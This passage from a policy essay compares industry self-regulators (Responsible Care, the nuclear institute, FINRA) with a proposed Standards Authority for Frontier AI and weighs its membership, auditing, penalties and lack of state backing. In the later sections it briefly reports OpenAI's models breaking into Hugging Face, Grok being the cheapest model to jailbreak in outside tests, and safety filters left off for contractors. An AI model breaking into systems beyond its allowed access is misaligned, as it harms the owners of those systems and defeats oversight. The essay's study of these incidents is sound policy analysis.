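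The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but every company that ran commercial reactors had joined, so he had no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The institute had an easier job than most industry bodies, since it had few members and most were local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to customers. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither the institute's inspectors nor the government's had noticed.

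Other industries have considered copying the institute. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, its president and former chairman described its methods to the presidential commission on the disaster (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil companies, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The following year, the oil industry founded a safety centre within its main lobby group.

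### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. By law, almost every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it. FINRA reviews a new firm before it can open, examines it regularly afterwards, and can fine or expel it. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then its largest penalty, for failures that included giving customers misleading information. Robinhood could not resign to avoid the penalty without giving up its business with the public.

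The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. This supervision also gives FINRA legal protection. Competitors who jointly punish another company would normally risk an antitrust case, but American courts have often shielded self-regulation in the securities industry because the SEC oversees it.

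Even this arrangement can fail badly. Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran the largest known investment fraud from a member firm. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all examined his firm without discovering the fraud. FINRA argued afterwards that he had run it through an advisory business outside its authority. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

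### Five conditions and the evidence for them

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear institute | FINRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry screening | None for past pollution | The government licenses reactor operators | Reviews firms before they open |
| Inspection | Companies assess themselves | Teams inside plants | Regular examinations |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Fines, bans and expulsion |
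| Shared damage from one member's failure | Reputation | Reputation, and accident costs that the law divides among reactor owners | Reputation, and a joint fund for customers of failed firms |
| A state that can step in | Not to enforce the codes | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC can overrule FINRA |

The evidence on inspection is the strongest of the five, and most of it is discouraging. The studies of certification compared hundreds of plants inside and outside the programme, before and after the change, and found that audits of procedures made no measurable difference. Inspectors who watch people work may achieve much more, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the nuclear institute.

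Penalties probably matter, but the direct evidence is thinner than confident claims about them suggest. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, though they acknowledged that they had studied only one programme. After comparing it with the nuclear institute, they suggested that "informed outsiders" should impose the penalties, because a trade association lacks the legal power and independence to do it well. The chemical industry later introduced discipline and outside audits together, with no measurable result, so adopting formal penalties is evidently not enough. In his later comparison of several industries, King still puts sanctions first. He adds that antitrust law often prevents associations from imposing them, so successful programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

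King and Lenox also provide good evidence that poor performers will join a body that does not screen them. But screening may not make an industry safer, because a rejected company usually keeps operating without joining. Screening works for FINRA because a broker that fails it cannot open for business. A voluntary body must either admit careless companies or have no influence over them.

When one company's accident hurts its whole industry, companies have a reason to form an industry body, but not necessarily to behave better. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the rest. They found that the harm grew after a major crisis and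 shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. Yet members had not cut their pollution any faster than other companies. The industry seems to have repaired its reputation without making its members cleaner than their competitors, and an AI body could do the same.

The evidence that industry bodies work better when a government can step in comes from only a few examples. The nuclear institute and FINRA both have a government agency behind them, while Responsible Care had none that enforced its codes. But nuclear power and finance were already heavily regulated, and nobody can say how either body would have performed alone. The argument for government backing is still strong, because a member that can ignore a penalty or resign can stop complying whenever it wants.

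### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would examine frontier AI models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). That month, experts writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* thought the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on such a regulator.

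The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which then stalled. The fullest account, 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's reporting and attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

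The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Dario Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. By 24 September the proposed body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 李 adds that it would define how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which would be useful because so many are vague. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted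 it had the resources to keep up.

The group was considering well-known people to run the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise, but METR evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes would help set standards for METR's own work.

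By early December the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a leader or a set of rules.

### How the plan measures up

The group had not decided who could join. The authority would decide which models need evaluation based on their capabilities, which would identify the companies to worry about but not show whether they are careful. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. xAI is not one of the three founders either, although its Grok model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests.

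Inspection is the condition the authority is most likely to meet, because certifying auditors is one of its main tasks and labs have already begun to admit embedded assessors. How much inspection reveals depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor would have had to trace real traffic through Anthropic's systems to discover that its bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. The authority would also need to cover models that labs use only internally, or a serious problem could escape it, as Madoff's advisory business escaped FINRA.

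Stan reports that nobody has specified the authority's enforcement powers. It could presumably publish a lab's failures or withdraw its membership, but an expelled lab could keep training and selling models. Stronger penalties would be legally risky, because the founders would be combining to punish a competitor without a government supervisor like the SEC. The loss of federal oversight therefore removed an outside check and also made it harder for the authority to punish anyone.

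Labs share some of the harm from each other's failures. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, every frontier lab came under more pressure for rules. But a customer alarmed by OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so one lab's accident may also help its rivals. No law makes labs share the cost of an accident, as one does for nuclear reactor owners. A joint insurance fund, with premiums based on inspection results, would give each lab a direct financial interest in the others' safety. The authority's reported tasks do not include such a fund.

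A state that can step in can help an industry body change its members' conduct, but the present plan for the Standards Authority leaves this out. California can punish a lab that breaks its own safety framework, and the federal government has already forced one Anthropic model offline, but neither has agreed to act on the authority's findings. The nuclear institute can refer a stubborn member to an agency that already knows the plant and has clear power to close it, while the Standards Authority would have no comparable agency to call.

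### Arguments for and against the plan

The best argument for an industry body is that it can act quickly. Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, while Congress has debated AI for years without giving any agency clear responsibility for the most capable models. An industry body could write a standard, try it on real models and revise it within weeks. If Congress later wanted compulsory testing, it would have a working system to build on and could require labs to join the body.

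The labs also have the expertise and money that a standards body needs. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire excellent staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The labs can afford this more easily than a small government office can. Because only a few companies are at the frontier, a chief executive could not easily ignore a bad result the others had all seen.

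The main argument against the plan is that it is voluntary. The most careful labs would probably follow its standards, but the least careful could stay out or leave when a standard became inconvenient. Even the founders might leave, since Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it decided that acting alone no longer made sense. A joint standard would remove part of that excuse, but only if the other serious competitors accepted it too.

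Smaller companies fear the opposite, that the authority would have too much power over them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company has an obvious interest, and its safety framework came last of the twelve that SaferAI graded in 2025. But he is right to ask who writes the rules. If large customers began to demand models from certified labs, a voluntary standard would become almost compulsory for companies that had no say in it. A developer of open models might fail a test that assumes a lab can monitor its users. Giving smaller developers and independent experts votes would reduce this danger. FINRA's board, for example, has more public members than industry members.

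The authority might also give governments a reason to wait. According to 李, a person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. There is some evidence for this concern in the chemical industry. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reports that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned government safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors had some reason to relax if membership did reduce accidents, and they could at least check public records of accidents and emissions. Officials deciding how much to trust the Standards Authority would have much less information, because no law requires AI labs to publish comparable figures on their conduct.
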